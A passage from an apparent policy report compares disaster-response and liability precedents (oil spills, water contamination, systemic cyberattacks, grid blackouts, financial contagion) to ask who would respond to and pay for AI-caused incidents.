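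The government had the authority but not the means. The Coast Guard had no equipment that could close a well nearly a mile under water, so BP, which operated the well, and its contractors did that work under federal direction. BP also had the money. The Act capped its liability for damages at $75 million, on top of all cleanup costs, but BP waived the cap and agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. (A judge later found the company grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway.)

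By early 2018 BP put its total cost from the Deepwater Horizon spill at about $65 billion, roughly half the cash that Anthropic held in mid-2026. BP suspended its dividend, sold assets and settled with the federal government and five states for $20.8 billion, payable over more than 15 years. A company that stays in business can pay far more over 15 years than it can raise in a month. But BP could still sell oil after the explosion, whereas an AI developer whose models a government had ordered offline would have much less income to pay from.

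If the company responsible had been too small to pay, the trust fund could not have covered the costs that BP did. At the time, the fund could spend at most $1 billion on a single spill, less than 2 percent of what BP eventually paid. It was useful for paying early bills and settling disputed claims.

Federal control also caused friction. Disaster officials were used to plans in which governors lead with federal support, but under the oil spill plan the federal government leads. According to the Congressional Research Service, Admiral Allen said afterwards that trying to reconcile the two approaches during a major disaster was likely to produce a worse response. An AI incident could easily raise the same question of who is in charge, and officials might have only hours to answer it.

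### Flint and East Palestine

In 2014, while a state-appointed manager was running Flint, Michigan, the city began taking its water from the Flint River. Officials failed to require corrosion treatment, and lead from the pipes got into the drinking water. In January 2016 Governor Rick Snyder asked for a major disaster declaration and estimated the need at about $96 million, more than half of it for replacing pipes. FEMA refused because the contamination was not a natural disaster and had not come from a fire, a flood or an explosion. President Obama declared an emergency instead, which paid for water, filters and test kits but not new pipes. Its funding was initially capped at the usual $5 million.

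Snyder appealed unsuccessfully, arguing that the contamination was comparable to a flood because corrosive water had flooded the city's pipes over a long period, and that lead leaching into water was a natural process.

The responsible-party principle could do little for Flint either, because the main wrongdoer was a government. Residents won a settlement of about $626 million, of which Michigan paid $600 million. State taxpayers therefore bore most of a loss that state officials had done much to cause. The same could happen if a public agency deploys an AI system badly, unless the agency has a good legal claim against the supplier.

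The responsible party was much clearer in East Palestine, Ohio, where a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed on February 3, 2023, after a wheel bearing overheated. Twenty of the affected cars held hazardous materials, and some caught fire. The Environmental Protection Agency used the law on contaminated land to order the railway to clean up the site and pay for the work.

Ohio asked for a major disaster declaration in July 2023, partly as a backstop because Governor Mike DeWine worried that the railway's voluntary payments to the community might stop. President Biden ultimately refused, although there had been a fire. Even without a declaration, FEMA sent a team to support the response, went door to door to check on families, and appointed a coordinator for the long-term recovery. In 2024 the railway agreed to a settlement with the federal government worth more than $310 million, and to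 pay $600 million to residents and businesses.

### State action without state payment

East Palestine and Deepwater Horizon show that a government can take charge of a disaster and still make the company pay most of the cost. These cases weaken the argument that public help after an AI-caused disaster must amount to a bailout. Officials could order a developer to shut down a model, send their own specialists to restore a hospital network, and make the developer pay for both.

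Governments would need a law that lets them recover the cost of responding to an AI-caused disaster from the responsible party. The Stafford Act allows the federal government to recover its costs from someone who intentionally caused the disaster, which might apply to a criminal who misused a model but not to a developer whose model failed by accident. Ordinary negligence law is not much help. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to let Flagstaff, Arizona, recover the cost of an evacuation from a railway whose tank cars had derailed. The court held that taxpayers bear the cost of public emergency services unless legislators decide otherwise, and many American courts follow the same rule.

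Responsibility may be harder to assign for an AI harm than for an oil spill. The Coast Guard can see a slick, and a lease shows who operates the well, but several companies may share the blame for a harm caused by AI. This is a strong objection to naming a single responsible company in every case. It is a weaker objection to the oil law's order of payment, under which the fund can pay victims first and seek repayment from the companies later, so victims need not wait while the companies dispute their shares.

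American law has no such responsible party or trust fund for AI. If an AI agent brought down Delaware's payment systems, the governor could request an emergency declaration, and federal specialists could start work the same day. If businesses lost $500 million in sales, they would mostly have to rely on their own insurance, federal loans and lawsuits.

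## Systemic cyber incidents

A systemic cyber incident is a cyber failure or attack that spreads through shared suppliers or software to many organisations. An AI agent bringing down the payment systems of a whole state would be an example. An incident can have many victims without being systemic. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, but only Equifax's own network needed repair, and other businesses carried on as usual. Regulators and victims knew whom to pursue, and the company agreed to pay up to $700 million to settle their claims, helped by $125 million of insurance.

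A systemic incident halts work at organisations that the attacker never touched. Many of them then need the same specialists in the same week, and their insurers face many claims at once. In *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, an article for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Leiserson (2025) writes that cyber insurers are now fairly confident about pricing everyday losses. These include contained attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Insurers are much less sure about systemic losses, partly because companies everywhere run much the same technology.

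### Six incidents compared

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware reached Ukrainian businesses through an update to a popular accounting program. It spread to multinationals with offices in Ukraine and wiped their computers. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion worldwide, and insurers paid about $3 billion of it. The shipping company Maersk, which lost up to $300 million, rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It managed this only because a power cut had taken its Ghana office offline, which saved the one surviving copy of a crucial network database.

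The drugmaker Merck could not make enough of its HPV vaccine and borrowed doses from a federal stockpile. Otherwise, the victims mostly had the money and staff to recover. They had no one they could realistically sue, because the United States blamed Russian military intelligence. Only governments could respond to that, with sanctions and criminal charges.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but customers' staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10 to 20 percent. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million and sued CrowdStrike, whose lawyers said the contract capped its liability at a few million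 dollars. Governments issued advice and had little else to do. The victims could absorb billions in mostly uninsured losses because the disruption was short and the largest losses fell on rich companies.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut its pipeline in May 2021 after ransomware got into its business network. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, which its chief executive expected insurance to cover, and restarted the pipeline after five days. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the result for drivers as "short-lived gasoline shortages". Fuel suppliers could hire more tankers, but only the government could relax the limits on truckers' hours and waive the rules on fuel blends. Investigators also seized back about $2.3 million of the ransom, which no insurer could have done.

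Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the American health system, suffered a ransomware attack in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth, disconnected it, and doctors and hospitals across the country stopped getting paid. UnitedHealth had no outside cyber insurance. The attack cost it about $3 billion that year, and it lent more than $9 billion to providers who were short of cash. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, also made about $3.3 billion in advance payments to doctors and hospitals, and had recovered nearly all of it by July. Small clinics could have gone bankrupt waiting to be paid, even though the money to pay for care existed throughout.

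An attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 stopped its production for weeks and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Suppliers were harmed because they lost their main customer, even if the attackers never entered their networks. The incident was therefore systemic even though it started with the buyer rather than a shared supplier. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance policy in force.

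The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to Jaguar Land Rover, agreeing to cover most of the lender's losses if the company failed to repay. The cybersecurity news site teiss says the scheme was meant for exporters. The guarantee could cost taxpayers nothing, and it helps suppliers only if the carmaker pays them or resumes its orders. Before the government stepped in, an expert quoted in *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover threatens to hit British economic growth* (2025), from the British defence think tank RUSI, compared the attack to armed men holding the factory to ransom. The state would presumably have taken charge in that case, whereas officials tend to watch in cyber breaches of this size.

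In Costa Rica the main victim was the state. A criminal gang attacked the finance ministry in April 2022 and then hit nearly 30 public bodies. Customs and tax systems went down, traders went back to paper forms, and business groups estimated the lost trade at about $30 million a day. The government refused to pay a ransom that reached $20 million. President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on May 8, the day he took office, which let agencies spend and hire faster. At the end of the month another attack forced the public health service to switch off its computers. The government had authority from the start but too few specialists, and it relied on help from Microsoft, Spain and the United States.

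| Incident | Estimated loss | Insurance | State response | What ran out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | About $3 billion | Vaccine loan, sanctions, criminal charges | Means, for one vaccine |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom; no agreed wider total | Company expected cover for the ransom | Suspended trucking and fuel rules | Authority |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | About $30 million a day in trade | No known cover | National emergency, foreign help | The state's own means |
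| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3 billion for its owner | None from outside insurers | $3.3 billion in advance payments | Money, for some months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion for the largest US firms | 10–20% | Advice | Nothing |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | Reportedly none | Guarantee of most of a £1.5 billion loan | Money, for some months |

The size of the loss is a poor guide to whether the state had to act. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused larger losses than the attack on Jaguar Land Rover but required less government help. The length of the stoppage and the cash reserves of the firms furthest down the supply chain seem to have mattered more, though this is only a rough pattern based on six cases.

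### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck had $1.75 billion in property insurance that covered all risks except those specifically excluded. It claimed about $1.4 billion for losses from NotPetya. The insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents, and Merck sued in 2018.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in May 2023. The judges reasoned that the exclusion had always concerned armed conflict, not an attack that reached a drugmaker through accounting software. The insurers could have rewritten the clause to cover state-backed hacking but had not. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

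The dispute had by then lasted six and a half years. The parties disagreed about whether the attack met the definition of an event excluded from cover. Neither side disputed that it had ruined Merck's computers or, by the end, that Russia was probably behind it. Merck had enough cash to wait, but most of the 5,000 organisations that depended on Jaguar Land Rover could not have waited six months.

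Insurers have since tried to write clearer terms. From 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Applying this exclusion means answering two hard questions instead of one: who was behind the attack and how badly it impaired the country. Government schemes can have the same problem. According to GAO, the federal backstop for terrorism losses covers a cyberattack only if officials certify it as terrorism, which requires it to be violent or coercive.

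AI tools may make it harder to identify the attacker. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that Microsoft has evidence that state-backed Chinese groups now use the same automated hacking platform as ordinary criminals. If both use the same software, the traces it leaves are weaker evidence of who used it.

### Scales for grading an incident

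American officials rate cyber incidents on a six-level severity scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, drawing on the government's draft response plan. Level zero (white) is an unconfirmed or insignificant event. A level one (green) event is unlikely to have wider consequences, while a level two (yellow) event could. At level three (orange), officials expect a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy, and at level four (red) they expect a severe effect. Level five (black) is an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

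Officials treat incidents at level three and above on the scale as "significant", which justifies a joint federal group to run the response. The FBI pursues the attackers, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives victims technical help. Officials use the scale to decide who coordinates the work, but it has no dollar figures and does not trigger funding.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, grades cyber incidents after they happen. It was created because insurers needed a clear way to define which events a policy covers, as a hurricane's category can. A committee of experts aims to place each event in one of five categories within 30 days, based on its cost to the economy and the number of people affected. The cost includes lost business, incident response, rebuilding IT systems and disruption to suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR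 Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

The centre graded the spring 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op as a single Category 2 event, with a loss of £270 million to £440 million. It placed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3, which covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion, according to the car dealers' newsletter article *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (NFDA, 2025). The centre modelled that loss at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025, Reinsurance News), but warned that the figure could rise if the attack had damaged factory control systems. Nothing in British law depends on these grades. They also come too late to guide an emergency response. The government had announced its loan guarantee before the centre published its estimate. A grade would work better as a trigger for insurance payments, where a month's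 wait is tolerable and the alternative is a six-year lawsuit.

In 2021, Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to declare a "significant incident" for up to 120 days, with the option to renew. The declaration lets CISA coordinate the response and draw on a Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which can pay for technical help to public bodies and private companies. Congress gave the fund $100 million over five years, about 4 percent of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack.

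No one had spent any of the money by November 2025, more than a year after the Change Healthcare attack. Leiserson blames this partly on the test for a declaration, under which officials must judge whether "otherwise available resources" can deal with the incident. In the Change Healthcare case, it is hard to say whether the $9 billion that UnitedHealth lent to providers would have counted. If it did, private resources were large, but they depended on the goodwill of the company whose failure had caused the shortage. FEMA's per-person figure has faults, but it gives a governor a number to compare with the damage. Leiserson would replace the current test with something like the British categories.

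### From $2.8 billion to $1 trillion

The same GAO report gives a range of $2.8 billion to $1 trillion for the possible loss from one severe cyber incident in the United States.

The range combines studies of very different hypothetical events. An outage at one technology supplier may last hours, while an attack on the power grid could disrupt several states for weeks. Even for a single event, the estimated loss depends heavily on a few assumptions. Suppose an attack stops 10,000 firms, each of which loses $1 million a day. The loss is $30 billion if they recover in three days and $300 billion if they need thirty. If every dollar they lose costs their customers and suppliers another dollar, the totals double to $60 billion and $600 billion. If the firms later make up half of their lost sales, the totals fall. Researchers can make reasonable assumptions and still reach estimates that differ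 by a factor of twenty.

Better records would narrow the range, but victims and the firms that help them have the best data on costs and little reason to share it. GAO recommended in 2022 that the Treasury and CISA jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks warrant a federal insurance response. Both agencies agreed, but the recommendation was still open in April 2026.

### AI-enabled attacks in 2026

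On November 30, 2026, CISA warned about hacking platforms that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. It had responded to many incidents involving these platforms at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure companies. CISA found that the tools let hackers attack more organisations, faster and by more routes, without changing their tactics. Canadian officials handled cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target.

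The FBI followed on December 5 with a warning that such campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. But officials attributed most of the widespread American outages of the preceding weeks to technical faults, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

The clearest sign of strain on private recovery is a shortage of people to do the work. According to Greig, recovery firms told Reuters that they had seen 30 to 100 percent more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. Reuters reported that overwhelmed firms were turning victims away. A company with cyber insurance is not much better off than an uninsured one if neither can find a firm to help it recover.

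By then Japan had decided that the state should provide some of those crews. Its cyber agency declared an emergency in October, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Japan declares a national cyber emergency*. Railway operator JR East had lost 1.67 million email addresses, and a car rental company had lost scans of customers' driving licences. A ransomware attack on a single cloud provider was linked to the JR East leak and to leaks at public bodies. At one point the financial regulator told banks not to accept driving licences as proof of identity from new customers, an instruction that no private company could have given to every bank in the country.

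On November 6 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced a cybersecurity package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million) (ABC News, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). A "cyber rescue team" of public and private experts will give companies emergency help after an attack, and another team will help companies with weak defences improve them. The government will also do more to break into servers that hackers use, which it has been legally allowed to do since October. A private firm that did the same would generally be committing a crime. The package is small compared with Britain's £1.5 billion loan because Japan was mainly providing capabilities and legal authority.

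Three weeks later, the Department for Work and Pensions, Britain's largest-spending department, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday, November 26. It took several online services down as a precaution and confirmed a deliberate attack two days later. It did not disclose who was responsible, and there is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Pensions and benefits continued as normal, according to ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026). A longer attack that reached the payments would have been much worse. Doctors cut off by the Change Healthcare attack could borrow from UnitedHealth, but no private lender has a ready way to replace the income of millions of pensioners.

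### How far ordinary security goes

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) summarises the agency's position as being that AI has reduced the margin for error of organisations that neglect the basics but has not made established security practice obsolete. The NCSC judged that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Several experts in CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) take a similar view of AI hacking in general, including hacking by developers' own agents.

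This is good evidence about individual organisations, and it means that most AI-enabled attacks are a matter for private prevention. It is weaker evidence about the total number of successful attacks. If ordinary defences keep stopping 98 of every 100 attempts while attackers make ten times as many, successful attacks also rise tenfold, and so does the work for recovery firms. One of the additional successful attacks may also hit a supplier that thousands of careful organisations depend on.

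Ordinary practice also carries risks. Its first rule is to install security updates promptly, but NotPetya arrived in a software update, and another update caused the CrowdStrike crash. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer quoted by Matthews, describes the choice as either patching at machine speed and risking breakage, or delaying and staying exposed.

The NCSC does not expect existing security practices to be enough for long. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says the progress of frontier models is changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". An alliance of intelligence agencies had warned in June that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

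### A warning before any harm

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography (mathematical methods for keeping messages, passwords and payments secret) that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and updating any one product would not remove them. Neither company named the affected systems or published its methods.

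The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On December 2, before the public knew which companies were involved, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). This newer encryption uses different mathematics, and the new findings do not affect the American standards for it.

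The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office (ONCD) also judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. The next day, experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. The two developers have since confirmed that the weaknesses are real, but agree that the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public.

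So far the private sector has the money and most of the means. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large technology firms have backed the switch. The government provided a trusted place to take a dangerous secret and issued a warning that carried more weight than a company's would have. It can set the rules for its own networks and for the contractors who run them, but its advice is voluntary for most private companies.

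If attackers found the same flaws before organisations had replaced their encryption, private recovery would be difficult from the first day. A bank could switch to new encryption, but it could not restore the secrecy of messages that someone had already copied and decoded. Insurers would face claims from every sector at once. No party would be obviously responsible, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses but did not create them. A law that made the finder pay would discourage developers from looking, and other laboratories could still find the same flaws. A town's water company or a small clinic may not be able to afford to switch early, as large technology firms can, and its weaknesses could expose the larger organisations that connect to it.

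## Electricity grid failures and the cost of delay

A water company can usually keep pumping after losing its files, but without electricity it has only its tanks and backup generators. Most other services also depend on reserves during a power cut, and these run out at different times. Mobile phone masts often have batteries that last a few hours. Hospitals have generators, but these need diesel, and filling stations can't pump it without electricity. Within days, hospitals are competing with water companies and phone networks for fuel deliveries. A federal advisory council warned in 2018 that a major grid failure could also disrupt banking and transport, as Matthews recounts.

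The harm therefore grows faster than the length of the outage. Suppose the first day without power costs a city $100 million, and each further day costs $100 million more than the last because another reserve has run out. Three days would cost $600 million and six days $2.1 billion, so an outage twice as long would do three and a half times the damage. Real daily costs rise less regularly, but they also rise because reserves run out.

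An insurer can pay for spoiled food and lost sales months after a blackout, but that money can't keep a ventilator running on the third night without power. Someone also has to decide which hospital gets the last fuel tanker, and the tanker's owner may have promised it to someone else. Private companies may therefore lack the means and authority to respond to a blackout while the financial loss is still easy for insurers to bear.

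### How a failure spreads

Grid operators have to match supply and demand from second to second. Suppose three lines, each able to carry 100 units of power, together deliver 240 to a city. If a tree falls on one of them, the other two have to carry 120 each, so protective switches disconnect them before they overheat, and the city loses power. The power stations that fed it have nowhere to send their output, and some shut down to avoid damage, which can leave other cities short of power. Engineers call this a cascading failure.

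Grid operators normally keep enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line, so a cascade usually takes several faults or a mistake. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without anyone noticing. Over the next hour and a half, its operators didn't notice that three major lines had sagged into overgrown trees and failed. The cascade began just after 4:05 pm and blacked out much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario in about seven minutes.

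Restarting a grid is slow because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. Engineers begin with hydroelectric plants or a neighbour's grid, restore power to a few lines, connect a little demand, and repeat.

### Four blackouts

The 2003 blackout hit about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some American customers waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Epidemiologists later estimated about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The utilities restored the supply themselves, but the US Department of Energy (DOE) helped by ordering grid operators to use the Cross-Sound Cable between Connecticut and Long Island, which was ready to run but idle because of a permit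 dispute. DOE dates the order to the day of the blackout.

Most of the February 2021 outages in Texas were deliberate. A deep freeze knocked out an average of 34,000 megawatts (MW) of generation for more than two days, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). To prevent a total collapse, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off 20,000 MW of demand. Some of the cuts hit the gas wells and compressors that supplied the power stations, which deepened the shortage. About 14 million Texans had to boil their tap water.

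More than 4.5 million people lost power in the February 2021 Texas outages, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. Other sources count 4.5 million homes, which would be about ten million people. The official death toll reached 246, according to PS-Wiki's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. Power companies did the repairs, while the Department of Energy let plants run at maximum output and FEMA sent generators, water and blankets.

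Texas utility customers are still paying for that week. State regulators held the wholesale price of electricity at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for days, and Brazos, a large electricity cooperative, went bankrupt after ERCOT billed it about $2 billion. Texas then let gas utilities borrow about $3.5 billion to cover their fuel costs. Their customers are repaying it through a charge on their bills that will last well over a decade. A similar arrangement spreads about $2.9 billion of electricity-market debts over as long as 30 years. Taxpayers avoided most of these costs only because the state could make customers pay, including those who had lost power.

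On April 28, 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in a cascade lasting about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames a combination of factors that included oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Power stations disconnected because the voltage was too high. Some had been helping to hold it down, so losing them pushed it higher.

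Operators restored power using hydroelectric plants and links to France and Morocco, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). This took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Meanwhile, Spain sent out 30,000 police, and rescuers helped about 35,000 passengers off stranded trains.

The Ukrainian blackout of December 23, 2015 was much smaller, but hackers caused it. They got into the networks of three regional electricity companies through infected email attachments and spent months there before taking over the operators' screens and opening circuit breakers at about 30 substations, which cut off some 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and jammed a call centre with fake calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within six hours, but the control centres still weren't fully working two months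 later. American officials helped investigate, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

| Blackout | People affected | Deaths | Estimated cost | Longest outage | State action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North-east America, 2003 | 50 million | About 90 extra in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | 4 days, with longer rolling cuts in Ontario | Order to use an idle cable, joint inquiry |
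| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 customers | None reported | No agreed figure | 6 hours | Investigation, later US charges |
| Texas, 2021 | 4.5 million or more | 246 | $80–130 billion | 4 days | Leave to run plants at full output, disaster aid |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Nearly 60 million | About 8 reported | €1.6 billion in Spain, by a business lobby's estimate | 16 hours | Police, rescue of passengers |

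Private or largely private operators restored the power in every case. The Iberian blackout affected at least six times as many people as the Texas blackout but cost a small fraction as much. Part of the difference in cost comes from the Texas storm, which would have burst pipes and closed roads even without a blackout, but Spain and Portugal also had power back before most reserves ran out.

### Who can give orders

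The main American emergency power over electricity is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935. Congress gave this power to the Secretary of Energy when it created the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. The Secretary can order companies to generate, connect and deliver electricity in wartime, or when an emergency arises from a surge in demand, a shortage of power, equipment or fuel, or "other causes". Under the wording DOE reproduces, the Secretary can issue an order before a blackout starts.

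DOE now uses this power often. It issued more than 40 orders and extensions between May 2025 and March 2026, more than in any comparable period of the past two decades, according to the trade magazine POWER. The numbering of its 2026 orders alone had reached 53 by November 30 (DOE, 2026). But the number of orders is a poor measure of how often the grid came close to failing, because many of them keep old plants open, such as a Michigan coal plant that its owner had planned to shut in May 2025. Others are closer to emergency measures, such as those letting grid operators call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort.

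In 2015 Congress added a stronger power for a "grid security emergency", which can be a physical attack, a solar storm or a malicious act through electronic communications that threatens the most critical parts of the grid. Once the President declares in writing that such an emergency exists or is imminent, the Secretary can order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore those parts, without notice if need be, for up to 15 days at a time. No president is known to have used this power.

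A hacker who used AI to attack power stations would fit this definition. A utility's own AI agent that opened the wrong breakers by mistake probably would not, because nobody acted maliciously. The Secretary could still use section 202(c) to keep other plants running, but that section is about producing and moving electricity, so it would be harder to use it to order 40 utilities to switch off the same faulty software. Even the stronger power covers the companies that own, run or use critical parts of the grid, so it might not apply to the developer that supplied the model.

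### The Lloyd's scenario

The best-known estimate of what a cyberattack on the American grid could cost is more than a decade old. It comes from *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's and Cambridge researchers. In its scenario, hackers plant malware in power station control rooms and wreck 50 generators, cutting off power to 93 million people across 15 states and Washington DC. Half the supply is back in three days, but some areas wait up to two weeks.

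*Business Blackout* puts the total loss at $243 billion, of which insurers would pay $21.4 billion, or about 9 percent. In the most extreme version of the scenario, the total passes $1 trillion and insurers pay $71.1 billion, about 7 percent. The scenario was designed not to trigger the federal terrorism backstop, in order to show how private policies would respond. The paper calls the scenario improbable but within the one-in-200-year range that insurers have to be able to survive.

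Insurers might pay a smaller share today because many have tightened their exclusions for state-backed attacks. The top of GAO's 2022 range for a severe cyber incident is also $1 trillion, but the range draws on earlier studies, so it is probably not an independent check. The Texas blackout is a better check. The main Lloyd's scenario comes to about $2,600 per person without power. If ten million Texans lost power, the lowest estimate of their losses is $8,000 each. Even if the storm, rather than the outage, caused half of that, the main scenario looks low for outages lasting several days.

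### Where AI comes in

AI would probably help attackers most with preparation. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid needed months to learn how three companies' systems worked, and the platforms that CISA warned about in November 2026 automate parts of that work. Physical protection is harder to get around. In the Lloyd's scenario, the malware reaches more than 100 sites, but protective equipment prevents damage at 57 percent of the infected control rooms. Utilities would have the most trouble recovering on their own from an attack that destroys equipment. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, which often takes more than a year, so utilities that lost dozens at once might be unable to replace them quickly even with enough money and crews.

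AI could also fail while helping to run the grid, as in the DeepMind example of an agent that overloads a line needing maintenance. The 2003 blackout is a fairly close precedent, because the operators trusted software that had stopped warning them. A grid should normally survive one faulty agent at one utility. The damage would be much worse if the same product failed at neighbouring utilities at the same time. Spain could restart with help from France and Morocco only because their grids were still running.

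By early December 2026, no official had publicly blamed AI for a blackout, whether through an attack or a control failure. But AI has already helped to cause a physical problem for the grid through data centres.

### When data centres disconnect together

At 7:56 am on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, so the effect on customers should have been small. But data centres set their equipment to switch to backup generators when the voltage fluctuates, and almost 3,000 MW of data centre demand left the grid. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused roughly another 1,100 MW to disconnect. Total demand fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW on the grid that PJM runs for all or part of 13 states and Washington DC. PJM's operators cut generation and restored the balance in under the 30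 minutes allowed, taking no more than nine.

This was the largest event of its kind in PJM's history, about two and a half times the size of similar ones in July 2024 and February 2025. No one lost power, no AI system made a bad decision, and the data centres do far more than run AI. But a larger disconnection could plausibly bring down a grid already short of voltage control. Excess voltage brought down the Iberian grid, although there power stations disconnected rather than customers. DOE's emergency orders ask data centres to make the same switch during shortages, which helps when operators request it but is dangerous when thousands of megawatts switch without warning.

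Disconnecting early protects a data centre's expensive machines and keeps its customers online, while the risk falls on everyone else connected to the grid. Voluntary guidance did little to change this. In May 2026 NERC, the non-profit that writes North America's grid reliability rules, issued a list of "essential actions" for grid companies after finding that they generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) makes clear that companies face no penalty for ignoring these actions.

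Six days before the Virginia event, FERC had ordered NERC to propose binding standards by the end of the year, saying the risk needed "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (FERC, 2026, *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*). The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October would apply to data centres and similar loads of 50 MW or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

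PJM's proposal aims to keep data centres connected during brief disturbances. NERC's first set of standards does not include this requirement, but PJM expects NERC to add it in 2027. Until FERC approves either PJM's proposal or the NERC requirement, a data centre that disconnects during a brief disturbance does not violate any federal reliability standard.

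## Financial contagion and the limits of private rescue

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one firm to others, including solvent firms, whose assets are worth more than their debts. It occurs through runs, forced sales and shared exposures. A depositor who empties an account at a troubled bank gets away safely but makes things worse for everyone who remains, much like a data centre that drops off a troubled grid.

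Suppose a bank owes its depositors 92 and holds 10 in cash and 90 in loans that customers will repay over several years, so it is solvent by 8. If every depositor wants their money this week, the bank has to sell the loans quickly, perhaps for 80 percent of their value. That brings in 72, and with the cash it can pay out only 82. The last depositors in the queue lose 10 in total. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound therefore still has a good reason to withdraw if others might.

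Forced sales can spread losses between firms that have no dealings with each other. Suppose an investment fund owns assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money, and has promised its lenders to hold assets worth at most ten times its own money. If prices fall by 5 percent, the fund has 95 in assets and 5 of its own money. It may now hold at most 50, so it has to sell 45. Those sales push prices down further, and other funds that own the same assets reach their own limits.

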